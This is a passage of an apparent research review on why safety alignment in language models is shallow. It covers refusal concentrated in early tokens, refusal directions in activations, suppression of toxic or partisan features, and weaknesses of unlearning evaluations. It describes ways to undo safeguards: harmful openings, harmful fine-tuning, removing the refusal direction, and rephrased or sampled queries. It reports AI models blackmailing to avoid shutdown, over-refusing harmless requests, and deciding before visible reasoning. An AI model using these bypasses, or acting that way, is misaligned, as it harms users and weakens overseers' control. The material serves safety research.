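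p_base(next token of the reply | request, first t tokens) > 1 − ε, for all t > t_c

So after some point, the base model is almost certain of every remaining token.

Near-certain predictions are hard to change. Training adjusts the weights, which changes the logits and therefore the probabilities. A token's probability p rises with its own logit at a rate of p(1 − p). This rate is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the same small change in the logit has about 25 times less effect. Lyu and colleagues combine these rates for all the tokens in the vocabulary and show that their overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares) is less than √(2ε). If the logits change by at most C per unit change in the weights, the probabilities at late positions change by less than C√(2ε) per unit.

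Late tokens also contribute little to the training signal. In instruction tuning, the push on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. If a refusal's first token has a probability of 0.05 under the base model and a later token has a probability of 0.99, the first token gets 95 times the push. Early tokens therefore determine most of each update, and the probabilities of late tokens barely change. Lyu and colleagues show that a similar argument holds for direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of replies.

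The theorem extends this from one update to many. Let ε_k be the allowance for uncertainty at late positions after k updates, η the learning rate and G the largest size of the training gradient. Their bound on how ε_k can grow implies

√ε_K ≤ √ε_0 + αηKG

where K is the number of updates and α is a constant that depends on how sharply the model's outputs respond to its weights. Given any tolerance, a small enough learning rate keeps the late probabilities within that tolerance of the base model's. The theorem takes for granted that training succeeds at the first few tokens and shows that it can do so while leaving the rest almost unchanged.

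The maximum learning rate depends on K, so the theorem in effect limits how far training moves the weights in total. Any model whose weights barely move will stay close to its base model everywhere. With autoregressive consistency, late positions change even less. If ε_0 is close to zero and αηKG is 0.1, ε can grow by only about 0.01 under the bound.

Real models meet the assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful reply. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. They argue that this is high for ordinary language, where many words could continue a sentence, and describe the result as a soft version of the assumption.

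At 0.5, however, the theorem is of little use. The overall size of the softmax rates never exceeds 0.5, so the limit of √(2ε) is informative only when ε is below 1/8, meaning the next token has a probability above 87.5%. With ε_0 = 0.5 and the same total movement as before, ε could grow by 0.15 instead of 0.01. The push on a typical late token would also be about half the largest possible, and there are many more late tokens than early ones. The mechanism probably contributes to shallow alignment, but the proof doesn't establish that it is the main cause in these models.

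Bach and colleagues instead propose that the training signal fades because later tokens depend on longer stretches of text. Late tokens that are hard to predict, such as the first word of a new paragraph, could help distinguish the two explanations. The signal should recover at those tokens if certainty weakens it, but stay weak if position does.

### Training at later positions

The direct remedy is to train on situations that ordinary safety data leaves out. Qi and colleagues further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a refusal sometimes followed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also included ordinary instructions paired with the model's original answers to preserve its other behaviour. The trained model diverged much more from the base model at later positions. When tests began the reply with the opening of a harmful answer, the share of replies that ended up harmful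 fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The deeper training often reduced the damage from harmful fine-tuning but still didn't prevent it from undoing the alignment. Protecting the opening of the reply was more effective. After Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the original chat model on 100 harmful examples, it gave harmful replies 88.9% of the time, compared with 4.6% when they added a strong penalty for changing the first five tokens. Much of what brief retraining undoes therefore lies in the opening. The penalty is mainly useful to companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data, since anyone else retraining the weights could leave it out.

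Learning to recover near the start of a reply doesn't fully carry over to the middle. Lyu and colleagues trained one copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from harmful openings and another to recover from harmful passages at varying points within a refusal. When tested with harmful passages at random points, the first copy failed to recover in 18% to 34% of cases, depending on the length of the passage, and the second in 3% to 6%. So a model may seem deeply aligned when tested from the beginning of a reply but be less reliable further in.

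Logit arithmetic can also provide the training signal. Bach and colleagues lowered the chat model's logits for tokens the base model favoured more, in proportion to the difference. This is the formula for moving away from the base model, applied only to some tokens. The change raised the divergence to between 10 and 6 along the reply and nearly eliminated harmful continuations after a harmful opening. The arithmetic pushes the two distributions apart whatever the text is about, so the larger divergence alone is not evidence of safety. To avoid running two models for every reply, they then trained one model to imitate a combined distribution equivalent to moving away from the base model with a = 0.2, with an added penalty on the tokens the base model favoured.

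### A decision before the reply

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, take the opposite approach. If the first few tokens largely determine the rest of a reply, a developer can put an explicit decision there. Their system prompt tells the model to write a line assessing the user's intent, then a line stating whether it will comply or refuse, and then its reply. They trained two chat models with reinforcement learning on conversations that spread a harmful request over several messages, mixed with ordinary ones. In one version, the reward depended only on whether the stated decision was right and whether a reply followed it.

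| Model | Condition | Safe replies, average of five tests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Original | 59.9% | 10.0% |
| | System prompt only | 66.3% | 8.0% |
| | System prompt and training | 90.4% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| | System prompt only | 71.8% | 14.8% |
| | System prompt and training | 93.4% | 26.4% |

Part of the safety gain came from refusing more requests overall, since both models refused harmless requests at least twice as often as before.

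Ma and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the trained and untrained models, giving both the system prompt. The divergence was spread over the positions where the assessment normally appears, peaked around the decision rather than at the first token, and then faded. They conclude that the effect of training has moved from the opening words of a refusal to the assessment and decision.

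Their measurement supports this only indirectly. To score every model on the same tokens, they used replies written by the original model, which contain no assessment or decision. They took the usual position of the decision from separate replies. The curve shows how far into a reply the two models differ, but not how they differ while writing an assessment.

Their experiments on the decision itself are stronger evidence. When they wrote a decision to refuse into the reply, even the untrained models always replied safely. When they wrote a decision to comply, the untrained models mostly gave harmful replies, while the trained ones remained much safer. Training had therefore changed what the models wrote after the decision, as well as the decision itself. How far this protection extended depended on the model. When they followed a decision to refuse with the beginning of a harmful reply, the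 trained Llama model held up well at first and then gradually gave way, while the trained Qwen model did only slightly better than the untrained one.

### Training on reasons

Developers can also change what the examples teach. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure in which older Claude models facing fictional dilemmas sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmail to avoid being shut down. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often each misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

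| Further training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| The same, 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

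Every example in the second row showed the right action in a very similar situation, but training on these examples helped much less than training on examples that also gave reasons for the action. The reasons were part of the visible reply because the models' separate reasoning mode was off. One possible explanation follows from the work on autoregressive consistency. A careful argument is harder to predict than a stock refusal, so it may provide a training signal at many more positions. Kutasov and colleagues measured conduct rather than divergence along the reply, so their results don't test this explanation.

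Their results are more direct evidence about the range of situations that alignment covers, another of the four measures of depth. Training on close copies of the test scenarios lowered misbehaviour in those scenarios but didn't improve the results of broader audits. The advice data did improve them, although in it the model advised people instead of acting on its own. Training a base model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in related experiments the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they don't fully understand why these methods work, and that their tests cover a limited set of failures.

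A later assessment from the same company, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), was less optimistic. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious kind of training generalised badly. But their success with one family of failures is weak evidence that training on reasons works in general.

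Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This matters for any method that relies on an assessment at the start of the reply, because if a model can decide what to do before it writes anything, where the decision appears in the text may not show when the model made it.

### What a prompt contrast should show

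If safety training mainly affects the opening of a reply, a prompt contrast on the chat model should be largest at the first few tokens. Suppose a chat model avoids goblins only by rarely beginning a reply with them, and a goblin prompt lifts this restriction. The probabilities for the first token will then be very different with and without that prompt. Once the reply has begun with "Goblins", the same model is continuing the same opening in both cases, so its predictions should be much closer.

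This prediction holds only if the prompt weakens the effect of training. A penalty on goblin openings that applies equally under both prompts cancels out of the contrast at the first token, as it does for whole replies. The contrast would probably also shrink along the reply in a base model, because the earlier text increasingly shows what kind of reply it is, so the prompt adds less information. A contrast that fades in the chat model is therefore weak evidence of shallow alignment. A better test would apply the four-way comparison of prompts and models at each position of the same complete replies. If alignment is shallow, most of the training effect that depends on the prompt should be in the first few tokens.

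Angell and colleagues made harmful replies much more common by steering only the start of each reply. This result fits the prediction but doesn't test it.

Ma and colleagues' study includes a prompt contrast measured by token position. Two conditions used the same untrained weights and differed only in whether the model had the system prompt. The distributions diverged sharply at the first token and, contrary to the simple prediction, stayed apart throughout the reply. However, this is a poor test. The prompt asks for an assessment and a decision before the reply, but the scored text contained neither, so it violated the prompt from the first token onwards. The prompt also didn't ask for a behaviour that training had suppressed.

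A simpler experiment would apply amplification or tilting to only the first five or ten tokens, then sample the rest normally under the default prompt. If a suppressed behaviour appeared about as often as when the arithmetic ran throughout the reply, safety training would be suppressing it mainly in the opening tokens. If replies began to show the behaviour but then stopped, training would also be suppressing it later in the reply.

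## Traces inside the model, including the refusal direction

Comparing outputs shows which tokens training made rarer, but not what the model still computes before it chooses a token. Researchers with access to the weights can look for this in the activations, the model's internal states. Much of this work also relies on subtraction. The results suggest that training often leaves the internal basis of a behaviour in place, although finding such a trace doesn't prove that the model still uses it.

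### Subtracting activations

To find a direction for goblins, an experimenter could run a model on 100 prompts that lead to goblin stories and 100 that lead to other stories. They would average one layer's activations over each set and subtract:

direction = average activation on goblin prompts − average activation on other prompts

Features the two sets share, such as grammar and story format, largely cancel, as they do when subtracting logits. The experimenter can then measure how far a new activation extends along the direction. They can also add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes, which researchers call steering.

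A direction reaches the output through the unembedding matrix, W, which turns the last layer's activation, h, into logits. Apart from a rescaling step just before it, logits = W × h. The logit difference between a target prompt and a default prompt is therefore

z_s − z_0 = W × (h_s − h_0)

So at the last layer, a difference in activations becomes a difference in logits through a single multiplication.

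Working back from a logit difference to the internal change that caused it is harder, because many changes can produce the same difference. Suppose an activation has only three numbers, and the logit of "Goblins" minus the logit of "The" equals the first number plus the second. Raising the first by 2, raising the second by 2 or raising both by 1 would each increase the difference by 2, and changing the third would have no effect. Real activations have thousands of numbers and pass through dozens of layers, so far more changes can produce the same difference.

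### Persona vectors

Among methods that use a model's activations, the one most similar to prompt contrast is the persona vector, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers build one from paired system prompts by taking the average activations under a prompt that encourages a trait and subtracting the average under a prompt that discourages it. A prompt contrast is recomputed at every token, but a persona vector is fixed, so researchers can apply it to any conversation, including one in which no prompt mentions the trait. The role-play objection also applies to persona vectors, because the paired prompts ask the model to act out the trait.

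A persona vector may also not be unique. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) consider adding a × v to the activation at a middle layer, where v is a vector and a is a small number. The logits change by about a × J × v, where the matrix J gives the rate at which each logit changes with each number in the activation. If J × u = 0 for some vector u, then v and v + u have the same effect on the output, although they point in different directions.

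Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on two chat models and five traits, including formality and sentiment. Adding random perpendicular directions to a steering vector barely changed how strongly the text showed the trait. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two sentiment vectors had a similarity of −0.54 but had similar effects on the text.

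Perhaps pushing in largely opposite directions produced similar text simply because neither push did much. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on the experiment, but J changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may have one on another. Even so, successful steering along a vector doesn't establish that the model represents the trait that way.

### The refusal direction

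The best-known internal direction concerns refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) subtracted average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests but hardly changed their scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too, including one that declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying this could be dangerous.

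Control by a single direction makes refusal look very shallow if depth is measured by counting internal dimensions. But a single direction can control a behaviour even if training changed much more than that direction. Arditi and colleagues also report that the direction is present in base models, so safety training probably built on it instead of creating it. They chose each direction for its effect on refusal, so their results show that such a direction exists but not that it is the only one.

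In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used an optimisation procedure, rather than averaged activations, to search for directions that affect refusal. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions that control refusal. A cone contains every combination of a few basis directions with weights of zero or more. The effect became less reliable as they added dimensions, especially in smaller models.

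The basis directions were perpendicular, but this didn't make them independent. Removing one in an early layer could change how strongly later layers expressed another, because the layers in between mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter condition, that removing either direction must leave the other's strength unchanged in every layer. They found several directions that nearly met it and still affected refusal, and their effects partly added up. This is good evidence for more than one mechanism. However, they optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, so the number of directions doesn't show how many mechanisms a model ordinarily uses.

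Models also refuse for different reasons, such as a request being harmful, beyond their ability or missing essential information. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had almost the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more information.

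Joad and colleagues treat similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 as a sign that the directions are distinct. But two random directions in thousands of dimensions would have a similarity near zero, so this overlap is considerable. Some of it may come from the method, because ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting an average over the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two categories and the harmless pool were three perpendicular vectors of equal length, this shared subtraction alone would give a similarity of 0.5. The directions' common effect on refusal could therefore come partly from a push away from ordinary harmless prompts.

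Removing the direction for safety refusals gave clearer evidence of separate components. Safety refusals mostly disappeared, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Subtracting activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones mixes harmfulness with refusal, because chat models usually refuse harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the two by token position in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. A chat format adds a few fixed tokens between the user's request and the reply. At the last token of the request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the last fixed token, they grouped by whether the model would refuse, so activations on harmful requests that the model accepted resembled those on harmless ones.

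They then tested whether the two directions play different roles. After each harmless request, they added a question about whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The first result is the stronger evidence, because "Certainly" sounds like the opposite of a refusal. The second is ambiguous because, as a commenter on the researchers' summary pointed out, "No" in this test is an answer, not a refusal. If the refusal direction simply promotes negative words, the model would keep answering "No" however it interpreted the request. The researchers replied that the direction does seem to encode refusal words more than a decision to decline.

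If a model represents a request as harmful but doesn't refuse it, this suggests that training added a separable refusal step after recognition and left the earlier processing largely intact. For example, suppose training discourages goblins by adding a late step that blocks the word whenever a story calls for one. If an unusual wording gets past that step, the model should still represent the story as calling for a goblin. If training had instead changed how the model represents stories, recognition and avoidance should fail together. Recognition without refusal doesn't show that the model can still carry out the request.

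Findings differ on how often models still represent a harmful request as harmful when they fail to refuse it. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that, in most of the models it studied, the representation of harmfulness was weaker when refusal failed. *HARC* (2026) reports that this representation can fade while the model processes a request and return during the reply.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested the separation on 15 chat models. For each pair of models, they took the requests that one refused and the other answered, and checked whether each model's internal harm score followed its own decisions. Their statistic is zero for any score that depends only on the request. For the harm score, it was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply, compared with 0.45 for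 the model's probability of opening with a refusal. This confirms that activations at the end of the request carry little information about the decision. Just before the reply, the link to the decision appeared about halfway through the layers and grew stronger towards the last.

Mishra and colleagues then tested whether the internal score detects harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. They reworded harmful requests to sound harmless and harmless requests to sound harmful, and set every detector to the same false-alarm rate as the model's own refusals.

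| Detector | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Probe at the end of the request | 32% |
| Classifier that sees only the text | 33% |
| Score based on average activations, just before the reply | 44% |

The probe at the end of the request did no better than refusal itself or a classifier with no access to the model. It may detect little more than the wording of the request, which any good text classifier can pick up and which safety training need not have affected. The last score caught more, but it followed the model's decision, so it is better described as a finer measure of how close the model came to refusing.

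The labels for refusal were also unreliable. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase, but an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that were labelled as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial, sanitised or differently worded refusals. In some apparent cases of recognition without refusal, the model may therefore have recognised the harm and refused without using a stock phrase.

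### Toxic components after preference training

Research on toxic language looks at the weights as well as the activations. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, an early language model with 24 layers. Part of each layer compares the current activation with 4,096 stored patterns and adds a fixed vector for each one:

output = sum of (strength of match with pattern i) × (vector i)

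Each vector raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to detect toxic comments, then searched the model for vectors that pointed in a similar direction. Many of these vectors raised the logits of insults or swear words.

They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. The average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208. After "Holy", for example, the trained model continued with "cow" instead of a swear word. The toxic vectors were almost unchanged, but the activations matched their patterns less strongly, so the layers added less of them. When the researchers re-activated the vectors, the toxic text returned. They conclude that DPO bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it.

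The unchanged vectors are weaker evidence than they seem, because none of the model's parameters moved much: their cosine similarities to their earlier values were all above 0.99. The toxic vectors were no better preserved than the weights that produced the improvement. The return of the toxic text is more convincing evidence of suppression, because the model actually produced the behaviour.

Later work also corrected the account of the mechanism. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) took several pre-DPO models and changed only the strengths of their toxic vectors, setting them to their post-DPO values. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of the effect came from elsewhere. Even a clearly interpretable component that changes in the expected direction may therefore explain little of the change in behaviour.

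### Partisan structure in Llama 3.1 8B

Political neutrality is a less safety-specific example. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences, most of them about politics, history or science. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the chat model described the proposal neutrally.

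Tam measured partisanship inside the model with a probe trained on the chat model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.935. Post-training reduced the standard deviation of the 84 prompts' scores along the probe's direction from 0.235 in the base model to 0.07 in the chat model.

Tam also used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, and identified five that corresponded to recognisable political positions. These were occasionally active in the base model but inactive in the chat model on all 84 prompts. Steering along two of them made the base model's text more partisan, but the chat model's text stayed balanced. Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure intact but cut its causal connection to the output.

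The evidence for both halves of this conclusion has gaps. Because the probe came from the chat model, its scores may not measure partisanship in the base model, as Tam acknowledges. The compression could partly reflect other differences between prompts. The probe does establish that the chat model can tell partisan texts apart, but many ordinary tasks require that ability, and it doesn't by itself imply a tendency to write such texts.

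"Cut" also seems too strong. In earlier work that Tam cites, steering the same chat model along the full partisan direction changed its text, although sometimes towards the wrong party. At the highest strength in the new experiment, the two political features moved the partisan score by about 1.3 and 1.5, compared with 12 for the full direction. The chat model may just need stronger steering. The suppression would then be partial, much as an instruction that looks ineffective can work once an experimenter amplifies it.

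### Features that only looked new

Researchers can also search for differences between a base and a chat model without choosing a topic first. They can use a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for both models and gives each feature a separate vector for each model. If a feature's vector for the base model has zero length, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

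Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the thousands of features that seemed unique to the chat model turned out to be present in both models at different strengths. They had seemed unique because the training method penalised the total strength of the features. If a feature has a strength of 10 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, and the penalty takes 1 off each, the crosscoder's values are 9 and 0, so the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. The penalty could also split one shared feature into a separate copy for each model.

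Dumas and colleagues replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps a fixed number of the most important features and doesn't penalise their strength. The spurious features disappeared, and the remaining ones were much easier to interpret. One responded to false statements such as "The Eiffel tower is in Texas", another to questions about the model's own emotions, and several to different grounds for refusal. The original error would have presented old features as new ones, making the changes from post-training look deeper than they were.

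Even accurate features may miss much of what changes the output. Dumas and colleagues took the base model's middle-layer activations, added the part of the chat-minus-base difference that the crosscoder captured, and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. This closed 60% of the gap in KL divergence from the real chat model. Adding only the part the crosscoder missed also closed 60%. The two shares needn't sum to 100% because the later layers are nonlinear. A sparse autoencoder trained directly on the chat-minus-base difference closed 88%.

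They also replaced the base model's layers with the chat model's, a few at a time. When asked who had trained it, the mixed model at first named ChatGPT and OpenAI. It correctly named Google only once the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25, so some of what the model learns in post-training takes effect late in the network.

### A forbidden word, layer by layer

Suppression by a prompt can also happen late. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer, with and without an instruction not to use that word. When given the instruction, the model still used the word in 5% of replies if its probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and in 44% if that probability was at least 0.8.

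Rana tracked the forbidden word through the model's 28 layers (0 to 27) with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to each layer's activation as if it were the final layer's. The word had almost no probability until layer 22. The table shows what happened at the end of the network for the words that were initially most likely.

| Outcome with the instruction | Final probability without the instruction | Final probability with it |
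|---|---|---|
| Model avoided the word | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Model used the word | 0.94 | 0.86 |

In the successful cases, the word's probability rose until about layer 25 and then fell, so the model had partly formed the forbidden answer before suppressing it. To test whether these layers matter causally, Rana replaced a late layer's activation with the one from the run without the instruction, which raised the word's probability by up to 0.38 in the successful cases. Replacing an early layer's activation had no effect.

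The lateness is partly unavoidable because the word itself appears only in the last few layers, which leaves nothing visible to suppress earlier. The early replacements also covered only one token position, so later layers could still get the instruction from the other positions. The study covers one model and suppression by a prompt, so it doesn't show that safety training works the same way.

It does reveal a problem for contrasts that move away from a forbidding prompt. The instruction made the forbidden word more likely in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes, or about one question in six overall. For those questions, amplifying the difference away from the instruction would make the word less likely, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model had no tendency to use it.

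### When a trace affects the output

Evidence from inside the model and from its outputs is most consistent about where refusal happens. Chat models differ most from their base models over the first few tokens of a reply to a harmful request. Mishra and colleagues found the decision in the activations just before those tokens, but hardly at all at the end of the request. Both results suggest that the model decides shortly before the reply begins. They also fit the idea that much of what the model computes about the request is the same whether or not it refuses.

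The two kinds of evidence conflict when a trace is readable but has little effect. In Tam's experiment, steering along a political feature moved the internal partisan score by exactly the same amount in both models. The shifts had to be equal because they depend only on the angle between the feature and the partisan direction. But only the base model's text became noticeably more partisan, so an auditor who looked only at the score would have wrongly concluded that steering affected both models equally.

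A behavior can also be visible in the output but hard to predict from the model's internal states. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mark tests with a symbol, and no technique reliably predicted the symbol from the internal states, although the model must have computed something that led to it. Contrastive Decoding Diffing also showed that activation methods aren't always more sensitive than logits.

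An experimenter could test whether a trace contributes to a prompt contrast by running the model under the target prompt while holding the trace at its value under the default prompt. If the logit difference shrinks, the trace contributes to the contrast. If the difference stays the same, the trace may be a by-product, or another mechanism may have taken over. The second explanation is plausible because refusal has several partly independent directions, so the experimenter would need to hold related traces fixed at the same time before concluding that none of them matters.

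## What unlearning evaluations show about removal

Research on unlearning has the most developed tests for telling removal from suppression, because researchers specify what the model should lose (the forget set) and what it should keep (the retain set). Ideally, the unlearned model would be indistinguishable from one that never saw the forget set. Training such a model for comparison is infeasible for today's large models, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* points out, so most studies rely on indirect measures. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by using invented facts. TOFU, for example, contains questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, so researchers can use little compute to train one copy of a model on all of the authors and another on only the retain set.

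Three unlearning methods recur in this research. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training update on the forget set, which makes the model less likely to produce that text. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats answers from the forget set as rejected responses in preference training. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the model's internal states in a random direction when it processes text like the forget set.

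### Asking and rephrasing

The weakest test is to ask the model about a fact it was meant to forget and take its most likely reply. A correct answer shows that the model still has the fact, provided the fact is hard to guess, but a wrong answer shows only that another reply has become more likely.

Even this simple test can be scored badly. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model trained to forget which language a fictitious author writes in. After unlearning, the probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, but the reply still contained the key word, "English". Multiple-choice tests can instead overstate what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a common four-option biology test, so a model can beat the 25% expected from guessing without knowing any biology.

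Rephrasing the question is a somewhat stronger test. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) cites earlier work in which a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books gave up some of the information when researchers changed the format of the questions. Translating the question can have the same effect, because unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others (*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, 2025). A model that reveals a fact only after rephrasing has suppressed it over a narrow range of prompts. Passing the test doesn't show that the fact is gone, because an untested wording might still reveal it.

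A prompt can also supply the answer it seems to recover. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined a 100-token prompt that a program had optimised until an unlearned model answered about 55% of 1,300 four-option questions correctly. Each answer takes two bits to specify, so the roughly 715 correct answers take about 1,430 bits. A prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, enough for those answers. But the program had optimised the prompt on fewer than ten questions, so it could hardly have encoded answers to the rest.

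The comparison of answer formats is more convincing. With such a prompt, the model scored 53.9% when it picked a letter but 26.3% when it had to write the answer. The prompt may therefore have made the model better at picking letters without recovering much knowledge that the model could put into words.

### Sampling many times

Sampling many replies is a stronger test than taking only the most likely one because it can reveal answers that are no longer the most likely. Suppose an unlearned model has a 1% chance of revealing a fact in each reply. The most likely reply would not reveal it, but 100 sampled replies would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of revealing it at least once.

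Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, turned sampling into a test with statistical guarantees. They draw n replies to a question, count the leaks and compute an upper limit on the probability that the next reply will leak. If none of the n replies leaks, the limit at 95% confidence is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

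This gives a limit of about 10% for 28 replies and 0.3% for 1,024. The limit shrinks with more samples but never reaches zero. The guarantee is looser when replies can leak to different degrees. If none of 1,024 replies leaks more than a chosen amount, the probability of a larger leak could still be as high as 3.8%.

Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its most likely replies suggested that the information was gone, but sampling produced correct answers, and for 38% of the questions the upper limit on the chance of a leak was above 10%. This doesn't mean that more than 10% of replies leaked, because a small sample also gives a high limit. They also found that, on a TOFU question, some unlearning methods had identical scores for the most likely reply but very different distributions over 1,024 samples.

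They also proposed a remedy, training the model to give less varied replies to questions about the forget set. This can reduce leaks without removing any knowledge, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer will pass no matter how many samples a tester draws. The remedy may also be ineffective under heavier sampling. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, found that NPO with this kind of remedy leaked on 76.4% of TOFU questions within 128 samples, compared with 74.5% for NPO alone.

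### Leaks in models that never learned the facts

Reisizadeh and colleagues introduced leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of k replies. If each reply either leaks or doesn't, this is the probability of at least one leak. To estimate it, they draw 200 replies per question and calculate what share of all possible sets of k of those replies contain a leak. For example, if one of the 200 replies leaks, half of all sets of 100 contain it, so the estimate for k = 100 is 50%.

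The table shows the paper's results for a small Llama model on TOFU, with replies sampled from the model's full distribution. RULE, the paper's own unlearning method, samples from the model during training and adds any leaking replies to the forget set.

| Model | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Never trained on the forget set | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
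| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. The second row is a reason for more caution, because a model that had never seen the facts still "leaked" on 62.2% of the questions within 128 samples. Most of these apparent leaks must therefore be lucky guesses or scoring errors. One of their example questions, from a benchmark of news articles, is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. A model never trained on the article gave the correct number, 669, in one of 64 samples. The evidence that NPO left something behind is therefore only the gap between 74.5% and 62.2%.

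The same comparison makes very low scores harder to interpret. RULE leaked the facts far less often than the model that never learned them. If it did so by guessing freely but avoiding the right answer, its weights must contain information about that answer. Someone who noticed that a model suggested every plausible bus number except 669 could work out the fact. Vague replies would also produce a low score, but without revealing the fact, so a tester would have to read the replies to tell the two cases apart. The best result for an unlearned model is to match the model that never learned the facts, not to score as low as possible.

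Repeated sampling is an even weaker test of knowledge on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guessed at random among four options would be right at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore also scored free-form answers on the biology test. A model unlearned with RMU still leaked more as they drew more samples, while one unlearned with NPO produced gibberish. When they gave the NPO model a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", it chose that option more than 90% of the time. It passed because it had largely stopped answering, which doesn't show that it had lost the knowledge.

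Sampling settings also affect how much leakage an evaluation finds. Many programs sample only from the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. On TOFU, leaks barely increased with the number of samples at a threshold of 0.2, but increased sharply at a threshold of 1, which allows every token. A plausibility floor in prompt contrast could also hide leaks by excluding low-probability tokens. Reisizadeh and colleagues also found that once a model had sampled the first token of a forgotten answer, it often continued with high confidence. Unlearning can therefore be shallow in the same sense as refusal training, with most of the suppression at the start of the answer.

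### Reading the activations

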